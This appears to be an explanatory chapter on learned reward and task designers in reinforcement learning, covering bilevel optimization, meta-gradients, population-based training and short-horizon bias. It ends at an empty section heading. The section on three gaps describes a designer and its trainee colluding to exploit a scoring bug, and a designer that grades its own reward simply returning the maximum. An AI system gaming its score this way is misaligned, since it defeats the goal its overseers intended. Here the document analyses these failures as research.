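# How learned designers of rewards and objectives fail, and how to check them

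## One learner setting the goals of another

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. A training run is the long process of trial and correction that turns a random policy into a useful one. People usually write the reward function, the rule that computes the reward, and they mostly do so by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function this way.

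In some systems, one learner, the designer, sets the reward, tasks or scores on which another learner, the subordinate, trains. Whatever the designer sets is called the designed objective. An optimization process changes the designer, or its output, to raise an outer score, which is usually the subordinate's result on the real task. The designer can therefore fail in the same ways as any other optimized system. It can reach a high outer score in a way nobody wanted, and it can use the subordinate to do so.

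### A key, a door and a written reward

DoorKey is a small grid puzzle in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid and gets a reward only at the goal. An agent that starts by moving at random hardly ever gets there, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write a better reward for the eight-by-eight version. The model read a description of the game and produced a short Python function that returns a reward at every step and can, for instance, add a one-time bonus for picking up the key. A standard learning algorithm then trained an agent on that function for 500 episodes, an episode being one attempt at the puzzle. The program measured how often the agent finished and sent the model its old code,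 the results and a note of suspected faults, and the model revised the function. After at most three such rounds came a full run of 3,000 episodes. Agents with only the environment's own reward finished 2.3% of the time, and agents with the revised reward 97.6%. (Wang and colleagues recovered much of that gain with a prompt that merely listed the typical faults, so the round-by-round feedback deserves only part of the credit.)

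Here the language model is the designer, the grid-world agent is the subordinate, the Python function is the designed objective, and the success rate is the outer score. The agent's training is the inner loop, and the slower rounds of revision around it are the outer loop. The outer loop improves only the code and never changes the model's weights, so this is a rather mild case of a designer that learns.

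### The bilevel problem

Stated generally, the task is to choose the designed objective so that the subordinate trained on it does best on the outer score. Mathematicians call a problem of this shape bilevel optimization, because the result of one optimization depends on a second one nested inside it. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, put it in two lines for simulated robots. The inner line is

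$$\pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, P)} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \Big]$$

and the outer line is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; J(\pi_r).$$

In the inner line, $r$ is a candidate reward function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $P$ stands for the rules of the environment, and $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy $\pi_r$ collects the most reward under $r$. The outer line is a search over the available rewards $\mathcal{R}$ for the one whose policy has the highest outer score $J$.

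The outer loop is slow because every evaluation of $J$ requires a training run. Chang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 16 candidate rewards in every round. Their subordinate learned from $r$ alone, but other designs train it on both $r$ and $J$. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained the policy on the task's reward plus a designed one, and trained the designed one on the task's reward only. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward shaping, which adds a helpful extra reward to a sparse one, in the same way.

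*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) presents the same structure in a general form. A leader chooses a variable $x$, and a follower responds with its best policy. The variable may change the dynamics of the follower's environment as well as its reward, so the structure also covers a designer that builds tasks.

Both lines are idealized. A real training run stops well short of the best policy. Several policies may also tie for best, as *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) points out, and the formula then does not determine which one the subordinate will end up with.

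### The optimal reward problem

An older formulation does not assume that the subordinate finishes learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but equips them with hunger, thirst and curiosity. They fixed an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's entire history. The optimal reward function is the one that yields the highest expected fitness when that agent learns from it in environments drawn from that distribution.

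Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, wrote the problem in a form that a computer can attack by gradient methods:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\eta(\tau \mid \theta_0)} \big[\, G^{\text{life}} \,\big] \,\Big], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}.$$

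The parameters $\eta$ define the designed reward. The outer average is over randomly drawn starting policies $\theta_0$ and over tasks $\mathcal{T}$. The inner average is over the histories $\tau$ that can follow. A lifetime runs from the random start to the end of training and lasts $L$ steps, usually spanning many episodes. The $r_{t+1}$ in the sum is the task's own reward, not the designed one. The designed reward affects the sum only by steering each policy update, which changes what happens next.

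A reward designer learns different rewards when it is graded on the agent's whole lifetime instead of on single episodes. In one grid world, object A has a value between −1 and 1 that is fixed for the lifetime but unknown at its start. Going to A can lower an episode's return, so a designer graded on each episode learns to discourage it. A designer graded on the lifetime learns rewards that lead the agent to try A once and then settle on whichever object turned out better.

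### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Singh and colleagues tested the seemingly natural choice of giving the subordinate the outer score itself as its reward. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The outer score, fitness, rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function was a table of four numbers, one for every combination of hunger and thirst.

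The best table gave the agent a reward of −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty, even though the fitness function does not include thirst. Every table that beat the best purely food-based reward included a penalty like this, but its size mattered a good deal. With rewards that valued water too highly, the agent avoided thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely.

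A learner can do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal because the learner is limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varied one such limit, the number of steps an agent plans ahead. The agent hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and from the worst position it needs to plan eight steps ahead. When it planned eight or more steps, no other reward could improve on a reward for eating worms. When it planned zero steps, it acted at random whatever the reward. In between, adding a reward for actions it had not tried recently helped greatly, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

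The effect was larger when they hid the worm until the agent stood on it. An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, compared with 0.0060 for an agent moving at random. With the best reward they found, which put a weight of 0.989 on untried actions and 0.147 on eating, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent with a proper memory of where it had looked ate 0.1153. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the advantage of a separate reward disappears as the learner's limits are removed. That is plausible, though their evidence comes from small worlds of this kind.

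A good designed objective partly corrects for one learner's weaknesses. That is the reason to have a designer, but it also causes some of the problems, because a different learner has different weaknesses.

### Three gaps

Between what people want and what the subordinate ends up doing, things can come apart in three places.

**The intended goal and the outer score.** The outer score measures only part of what the builders want. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the outer score in Chang and colleagues' experiments is forward speed, which doesn't measure wear on the joints. Often the quantity people care about can't be measured during training. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims at performance in environments the agent has never met. Since nobody can compute that in advance, the outer loop uses the score on a set of validation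 levels instead. Such a substitute can work well. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), a trained designer received its subordinates' validation results as its reward, and their results on separate test problems also rose, so the designer had evidently not just exploited quirks of the validation set. A test set from the same benchmark can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

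Designer and subordinate collude when both score well in a way that defeats the intended goal, even if neither intends it. Suppose DoorKey had a bug that counted an episode as finished whenever the agent bumped into the door twice. An agent on its own might rarely discover this, but a designer graded on finished episodes would come to favour rewards that lead the agent straight to the door, and both would score well. In the extreme case, the designer is graded on the same reward it hands out, so it need only return the maximum everywhere. A grounded reward, which depends on something neither learner controls, such as the result of running a program, rules out that extreme case, but the two could still exploit the DoorKey bug.

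**The outer score and what the designer pursues.** The outer loop keeps whatever scored well in the conditions it met, and more than one rule may score well in those conditions. This matters for a trained network, though not for a table of four numbers, which pursues nothing. Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran one world in which two objects, one good and one bad, swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to punish the agent's current habit a few episodes before each swap, which prepared the agent to change. That raised the lifetime return, but so would any rule tied to the 250-episode schedule. On another schedule, such a rule would presumably drive the agent away from a good object with no benefit. With a language model such as the one in DoorKey, the gap between the score and what the designer pursues has a different origin. The success rate selects among the model's drafts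 but doesn't change the model, whose tendencies come from earlier training.

Misgeneralization occurs when a learned designer, or an objective it has produced, works in training but pushes towards the wrong result in new conditions. Conditions can change even if nobody moves the system to a new setting. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can have a low error on the data used to check it and still lead to a very poor policy, mainly because the policy reaches situations that were rare in that data as it improves on the reward.

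The same reward can lead two learners to behave quite differently. In the food-and-water grid, Booth and colleagues counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry over 5,000 training episodes. With the same reward table, the algorithm DDQN averaged 232,055 such steps, while A2C averaged 107 and effectively never learned the task.

Overfitting to the subordinate arises here: the objective works for the learner on which the outer loop tuned it and fails for a fresh or different one. Booth and colleagues give a formal version. Let $M$ be the true measure of the task, $D_1$ the learning contexts used in tuning, and $D$ the wider range of contexts that matter. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is some other reward $r_2$ such that

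$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2].$$

A learning context in their sense includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment. Overfitting to the subordinate is the case where the environment stays the same and the learner changes. It does no harm to someone who wants a single trained policy and will then discard the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) argues that such a person has not really learned a reward function, and that many uses need one that can train a new policy with a stronger algorithm or a different architecture. Overfitting is not inevitable. Zheng and colleagues (2020) learned a reward with actor-critic algorithms, and it also helped agents that used a different method, Q-learning.

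A designer that aims at exactly the right score can also write a bad reward by mistake. Booth and colleagues observed human experts designing rewards, and one wrote a reward table under which the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Language models make the same kind of error, and Wang and colleagues flag it when the average designed reward exceeds 0.5 while the success rate stays below 0.2. An outer loop handles such errors comparatively well because they lower the outer score. In collusion the outer score stays high, and in the other two failures it can stay high until the learner or the conditions change.

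### Kinds of designer

Five kinds of designer recur in the literature. The first is a gradient-trained reward function, such as the network of Zheng, Oh and Singh. Its parameters follow the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the outer score taken through the subordinate's own learning steps. The second is a reward evolved through variation and selection, which *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* applied to the food-and-water grid. A related method, population-based training, copies the best of many parallel learners and perturbs their settings. The third is a language model that writes the reward as program code, as in DoorKey. The fourth is a judge, a model whose scores serve directly as the subordinate's reward. Its nearest counterpart in the bilevel literature is the reward model fitted to human preferences, which Shen and colleagues treat as a leader's choice of $x$.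 The fifth is a task proposer, which leaves the scoring alone and chooses what the subordinate, here the solver, will attempt. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) cite AMIGo, in which a "teacher" network invents a curriculum of goals for a student agent.

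## Choosing how the designer learns and how far ahead it looks

Anyone building an outer loop must choose a rule for updating the designer from the subordinate's results, and how long to train the subordinate before applying it. The length of training matters as much as the rule, because a setting tuned on the first hundred steps can do very badly over the next twenty thousand.

### The meta-gradient, step by step

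Zheng and colleagues (2018) start from the ordinary policy gradient. A policy with parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. After an episode, the learning algorithm makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Their subordinate receives the task's reward plus $\lambda$ times a designed reward $r_\eta$, where $\eta$ stands for the designer's parameters. For a single action, an update with step size $\alpha$ is

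$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{ex+in}}(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $G^{\text{ex+in}}$ is the discounted sum of both rewards from step $t$ onwards.

The outer score $J^{\text{ex}}$ counts only the task's reward, so the designed reward can affect it only by changing the policy. The chain rule therefore splits the derivative in two:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

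The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}}$ gives the change in the outer score when the updated policy changes slightly. It is another ordinary policy gradient, this time with the task's return $G^{\text{ex}}$ in place of the combined one. The factor $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ gives the change in the update itself when the designed reward changes slightly. The old parameters $\theta$ and the task's reward do not depend on $\eta$, so they drop out, and what remains is

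$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha \lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The outer loop multiplies the two factors, moves $\eta$ a small step in the resulting direction, and starts again from $\theta'$. The product is large and positive for a parameter that pushes the policy towards actions that then earn task reward.

Strictly, the outer score should come from a new episode played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reused the old episode, to reduce the experience needed, and reweighted each action by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take it than the old one. In tests on 15 Atari games and a few simulated robots, the learned bonus improved performance on most of them.

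### A two-action example

Suppose the subordinate picks action A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action B otherwise. In the real task, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The designer assigns a reward of $\eta$ to A and 0 to B, and the subordinate trains only on this designed reward. Both $\theta$ and $\eta$ start at 0, and the step size is 1.

The subordinate's expected pay is $\eta\,\sigma(\theta)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$, so one expected update gives

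$$\theta' = 0 + 1 \times \eta \times 0.25 = 0.25\,\eta.$$

The outer score after the update is $\sigma(\theta')$, and its slope at $\theta' = 0$ is again 0.25. Hence

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625.$$

The sign is positive, so the outer loop raises the reward for A. With an outer step size of 10, $\eta$ becomes 0.625. After one update, the next subordinate to start from zero then picks A with probability 0.539 instead of 0.5.

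The signal is much weaker if the subordinate has settled on the wrong action. At $\theta = -4$ the subordinate picks A only 1.8% of the time. The slope is about 0.0177, and because it enters twice, the derivative falls to about 0.0003, roughly 200 times smaller than before. A meta-gradient therefore gives very little guidance when the subordinate is firmly stuck on the wrong action, which is when a designed reward would be most useful.

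Sampling adds noise to the estimate. With one sampled action for the update and another for the outer score, the estimate is 0.25 if both are A and zero otherwise. Its average is correct, at 0.0625, but its standard deviation is 0.108. Reusing a single action for both purposes makes the estimate 0.25 half of the time, which doubles the average to 0.125. The reweighting does not remove this error, though large batches of episodes make it small.

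### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) needs no derivative of this kind. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained many learners at once, each with its own settings, and repeated a short cycle:

1. Train every member for a while, in their reinforcement-learning runs for one to ten million steps.
2. Evaluate each member on the score that matters.
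3. Replace a member in the bottom 20% with a copy of a randomly chosen member of the top 20%, including both its network weights and its settings.
4. Perturb the copy by multiplying each of its settings by 1.2 or 0.8, and resume training.

If the settings include the numbers that define a reward, the cycle is a designer. In a toy problem from the same paper, the outer score is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, but the learners can only follow the gradient of a substitute, $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, whose weights $h_0$ and $h_1$ are settings. Two learners start at $(0.9, 0.9)$, one with weights $(1, 0)$ and the other with $(0, 1)$. Trained separately, each brings one coordinate to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so it scores about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and perturbs the result, they reach the optimum. Most of the gain comes from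 the copying, and the perturbation adds a little.

The score in step 2 can be anything a program can compute. It doesn't have to resemble the objective the members train on, although Jaderberg and colleagues note that the two should be correlated. With populations of ten or fewer, results varied widely and were often poor, while populations of 20 to 40 gave steady improvements.

PBT changes the settings while the members of the population learn, so it produces a schedule of settings. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with the final settings fixed from the start, much of the benefit disappeared. An evolved reward is therefore likely to suit the stage of training at which it evolved, and the reward table from the end of a run may work poorly for an agent that is just starting to learn.

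### Capture the flag

The best-known designer of this kind was developed for agents playing a video game. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. In each game, two teams have five minutes to carry off each other's flags. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because a single win or loss was the only feedback on thousands of actions.

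The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and these points take 13 distinct values. Each agent had a table with its own internal reward for each value. Reinforcement learning trained the agent's policy on the rewards in its table, while PBT altered the table to raise the probability of winning. At intervals the program compared each agent with another from the population, using Elo ratings, as in chess, to estimate the probability that one would beat the other. If this probability crossed a threshold, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward table and settings, and each copied number had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again, which gave the new rewards time to affect its behaviour.

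On maps that neither side had seen, the agents won more often than strong human players, and a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than a team of two agents. The best agents with a hand-tuned reward levelled off below that standard. The agents with the hand-tuned reward also had a simpler architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evolved rewards.

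Even with an outer score as unambiguous as winning a match, the trained agents could still be exploited. Two professional games testers practised for six hours against a pair of agents on one fixed map, learned the agents' preferred routes, and then won consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games.

### Subordinates the designer cannot inspect

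A meta-gradient needs the subordinate's parameters and update rule, and PBT needs to copy its weights. Neither is possible if the subordinate belongs to someone else or is a person. One way round this is to build a model of the subordinate. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) studied agents that can give one another rewards. In their two-player Escape Room, one agent has to pull a lever, for a reward of −1, so that the other can walk through a door and receive 10. They argued that an agent would struggle to learn to reward the other for pulling the lever if giving rewards were just one more action, because reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, whereas the reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after several updates. Their agents instead differentiated through the recipient's update. Where the recipient's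 parameters were hidden, they fitted a model to its observed behaviour and differentiated through simulated updates of the model. This method still requires the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and it assumes that the recipient learns by reinforcement learning.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, dealt with the same delay by making each of the designer's episodes cover a subordinate's whole lifetime. Their reward function is a reinforcement-learning agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. The subordinate's learning rule becomes part of the designer's environment, so the outer loop takes no derivative through it. They tried this on a simulated robot arm, giving each new subordinate only 4,000 steps to learn. The designer's training used detailed rewards, but in the test it received only success signals. On tasks that differed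 only in the positions of objects and goals, subordinates with the learned reward succeeded more often than subordinates with a detailed hand-written one. The method is probably noisier than a meta-gradient because it doesn't use knowledge of the subordinate's update.

Work on leaders and followers goes further because the follower has its own aims. For example, a government sets tax rates but does not choose households' preferences. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) estimate the leader's gradient from records of the follower's behaviour, whatever algorithm the follower used to learn, but their formula still requires the follower's reward. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement too in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*.

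They assume that the follower maximizes its reward plus a bonus, of strength $\kappa$, for keeping its choices varied. That makes its best policy unique, and the leader's gradient then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \frac{B(s_t, b_t)}{\kappa}\, \nabla_\eta Q(s_t, b_t)\Big].$$

The partial derivative is the effect the leader's choice $\eta$ would have if the follower did not react, and the sum captures the follower's reaction. In the sum, $B$ measures how much better the follower's action $b_t$ is for the leader than the follower's average action, and $Q$ is the value of that action to the follower. Kusaka and colleagues built a small game in which the leader can force the follower to repeat a move that earns the leader a point. A leader that ignored the sum forced the move every time, so the follower learned to take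 another path and left the leader with nothing. With the sum, the leader learned not to force the move every time.

To compute $Q$ without access to the follower's reward, they infer that reward from the follower's behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the rewards

$$r(s,b) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

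where $s'$ is the next state, lead to exactly the same best policy. They do not lead to the same values, though, and the leader's gradient depends on the values, so a wrong guess can distort it by an arbitrary amount.

The leader's learning removes the ambiguity because each change it makes alters the follower's environment, and the follower responds with a new policy. A false reward that fits the follower's behaviour in one environment usually won't fit it in the next. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the combined estimates identify the true reward, up to a harmless constant, if the environments vary enough and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

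In one test, Kusaka and colleagues used a building with eight temperature zones, where the leader set insulation and airflow and the follower ran the heating and cooling. When they inferred the follower's reward only once, at the start, gradients grew to the order of $10^7$ and the leader ended up with a poor design. Inferring the reward repeatedly kept gradients near 10. It also produced a better result than giving the leader the true reward. They attribute this to the smoother estimated reward steering the search away from a bad local optimum, not to a more accurate gradient.

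The follower can use any learning rule, provided that it has found its best policy by the time the leader takes measurements. The method also needs a simulator or a model of the environment. Both conditions are strong, and the first rules out many uses of a reward designer, because a designer is often meant to help a follower that would otherwise never find a good policy.

| Outer loop | What it needs from the subordinate | Main cost |
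|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient (Zheng and colleagues, 2018) | Its parameters and a differentiable update | Memory that grows with each update included |
| PBT (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2017) | Intermediate scores and weights to copy | Tens of training runs in parallel |
| Search over rewards | Only a final score | A training run for every candidate |
| Designer trained by reinforcement learning (Pappalardo and colleagues) | A record of its experience | Many lifetimes and a noisy signal |
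| Gradient from observed behaviour (Kusaka and colleagues) | Behaviour after learning has finished | A simulator and a fitted reward model |

The number of parameters in the designed objective often determines how the designer should learn. Evolutionary search can handle thirteen parameters, but a network with thousands of weights needs a gradient or a trained designer, because blind search takes more runs as the number of parameters grows. Like evolutionary search, a language model that rewrites reward code needs little more than a final score, but it proposes informed changes instead of random ones.

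### Short-horizon bias

A designer that works with a subordinate still in training needs a horizon, the number of training steps after which the outer loop measures the score. Short horizons are appealing because each change to the designer requires a training run of that length. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short horizons can bias the outer loop's choices. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rather than a reward, but the two-level structure is the same.

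Their model problem is a bowl-shaped loss that the learner sees through noise. At every step the learner faces

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the steepness of the bowl in direction $i$, and the apparent minimum $c_i$ jumps around the true one, at zero, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, the mean and variance of each coordinate change as follows:

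$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] \leftarrow (1-\alpha h)\,\mathbb{E}[\theta], \qquad \mathbb{V}[\theta] \leftarrow (1-\alpha h)^2\,\mathbb{V}[\theta] + \alpha^2 h^2 \sigma^2.$$

In a steep direction the mean soon reaches zero, and the remaining loss comes from jitter, which the term $\alpha^2 h^2 \sigma^2$ adds to at every step. In a shallow direction the mean moves towards zero by only a tiny fraction $\alpha h$ per step. Cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter and so lowers the loss at the next step. It also slows progress in the shallow direction, but the effect on the loss appears only much later. An outer loop with a short horizon therefore cuts the rate far too early.

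Wu and colleagues measured the effect in 1,000 dimensions over 250 steps. A schedule chosen at each step to minimize the loss one step ahead finished with a loss of 63.86. The best constant setting reached 42.19. A schedule chosen to minimize the loss at step 250 reached 4.25 by keeping the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

The same thing happened when a decaying learning-rate schedule was tuned for a small neural network that learned to recognize handwritten digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The exponent that controls the decay differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest horizons, and the 100-step horizon produced learning rates that were orders of magnitude too small. After 20,000 steps, the network trained on the 100-step schedule had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the network trained on the 20,000-step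 schedule. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the first network was still clearly undertrained.

Better optimization does not help, because the outer loop had already found the best setting for the score it was given. Wu and colleagues had deliberately given it more computing power than would be practical. They point out that a poorly optimized outer loop may do better by accident, by getting stuck at a reasonable setting before it reaches the one that scores best. Improving the optimizer would then make the results worse.

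The bias occurs only when there is both noise and uneven steepness, as in most neural-network training. Without noise, or with a bowl equally steep in all directions, looking one step ahead gave the best schedule. Removing the noise only from the outer loop's lookahead produced the opposite fault, with learning rates so large that training became unstable.

In reward design, exploration is a close counterpart to the shallow direction, since it hurts performance now and improves it later. Zheng and colleagues (2020) point out that a score covering only single episodes penalizes the designer when an exploratory episode goes poorly and gives it no credit for the benefit to later episodes, so the designer does not learn to encourage such exploration.

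PBT also has a horizon, which is the interval between comparisons. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, published in 2021, describes the same symptom. Good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training, while PBT selects whatever scores best at the moment and ends up with weaker networks. The error is hard to undo because PBT copies members that are ahead now over members whose settings would have done better later, and those settings disappear from the population.

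### Bias and variance in truncated meta-gradients

A meta-gradient can in principle cover the whole lifetime, but most systems truncate it to a window of a few updates. They do this because the computer has to store every intermediate step to differentiate through it, and a lifetime may contain thousands of updates.

In the two-action example, if $\eta$ stays the same for $K$ updates, each update adds about $0.25\,\eta$ to $\theta$ as long as $\eta$ is close to zero. The derivative of the final score with respect to $\eta$ is then $0.0625\,K$, or 6.25 for 100 updates. A window that covers only the last update gives 0.0625. Truncation gets the sign right here but makes the derivative too small, so the designer learns only slowly. The sign can also be wrong if a reward's early effect differs from its late effect, as it does with exploration.

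Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, separated two kinds of error. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over endless repetitions, and variance is the scatter from one repetition to the next. For a subordinate that makes $K$ updates, their full derivative has the form

$$\nabla_\eta J_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\tau_k)\,(u_k + c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{k-1})\,\big].$$

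Here $\tau_k$ is an episode played after update $k$, $R(\tau_k)$ is its return, and $u_k$ is the derivative of the episode's log-probability with respect to $\eta$. The $u_k$ term accounts for the effect derived above, where the designer changes the policy and the policy affects the return. The terms $c_0$ to $c_{k-1}$, together called the sampling correction, account for the designer's less obvious effect on the training data. A designed reward that changes an early policy also changes the experience that policy collects, so all later updates learn from different data. Each $c_j$ is the same kind of derivative as $u_k$, taken for the batch of experience used in one earlier update. Most meta-gradient algorithms, including that of Zheng and colleagues (2018), leave out the sampling correction.

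Leaving out the correction can send the designer in the wrong direction. In a simple choice problem where the outer loop tuned two learning rates, one for early and one for late training, the uncorrected derivative moved both away from the optimum, even with no truncation. With the correction, both settled at the optimum. However, including the correction can make the derivative much noisier. The full, corrected derivative over 79 updates had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected one-update window, in part because the one-update estimate was about ten times too small. Collecting more experience for each of the subordinate's updates, which normally reduces noise, makes the correction noisier.

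Longer windows usually reduced the bias. In a grid world where two objects swapped values every 6,400 steps, window length had the largest effect on the quality of the designer's solution. The correction helped with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies, which perturb the designer's parameters at random and compare the resulting scores, learned quickly but then drifted away from the solution they found. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of these estimators was good enough to train a complex designer. Their problems were small, so the exact trade-offs may differ elsewhere, but the noise is unlikely to be easier to handle in larger problems.

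### An estimate of the remaining lifetime

Zheng and colleagues (2020) repaired part of the damage by adding a second network that predicts how much task reward the subordinate will still collect before its lifetime ends. The outer loop adds up the rewards for $n$ steps and uses the prediction for the rest:

$$\hat{G}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V(\tau_{t+n}).$$

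Here $\tau_{t+n}$ is the history of all episodes up to step $t+n$, and $V$ is the predicting network, which learns by comparing its earlier predictions with what happened later. If an agent discovers that an object is worthless, its current episode looks bad, but the predicted remainder goes up, so the designer gets credit for encouraging the agent to visit the object.

A designer with this lifetime score did better than one with an episode score in three worlds where exploration had to extend over several episodes. One of these worlds had more than three billion possible states and required the agent to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. The reward network did much worse when it saw only the current step than when it had a memory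 of the lifetime so far.

The prediction lets the score cover more of the future, but the derivative still covers only $N$ updates, so it misses any influence that works through a longer chain of updates. The predicting network is also trained on past lifetimes, and its errors pass directly into the designer's gradient.

Two later proposals, both from 2021 and cited by Vuorio and colleagues, address the truncation caused by the window but omit the sampling correction. Bonnet and others combine several window lengths in a single update, while Flennerhag and others change the objective inside the window. The reinforcement-learning designer of Pappalardo and colleagues does not use a window, and the memory it needs does not depend on how the subordinate learns. However, its lifetimes were only 4,000 steps long, and it is unknown whether its noisier signal would still be usable over millions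 of steps.

Kusaka and colleagues avoid the window differently, by differentiating the follower's final policy and ignoring the path that led to it. This rules out short-horizon bias, but it also leaves learning speed and exploration out of the calculation. In the worm-hunting experiments of Sorg, Singh and Lewis, a separate reward stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead. If a designer assumes a perfect learner, its calculation will show no benefit from a reward that makes up for the learner's limits.

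Anyone who cannot run a full lifetime for every outer step can still measure how much the horizon matters, as Wu and colleagues did. They fitted the same two numbers at horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps, then ran each result for the full 20,000. If the chosen settings keep shifting as the horizon grows, the shorter horizons are too short. A longer horizon also gives the designer more ways to raise the final score by unwanted means, so it is worth inspecting more than the score in the long runs.

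## Finding out what the designer's score rewards

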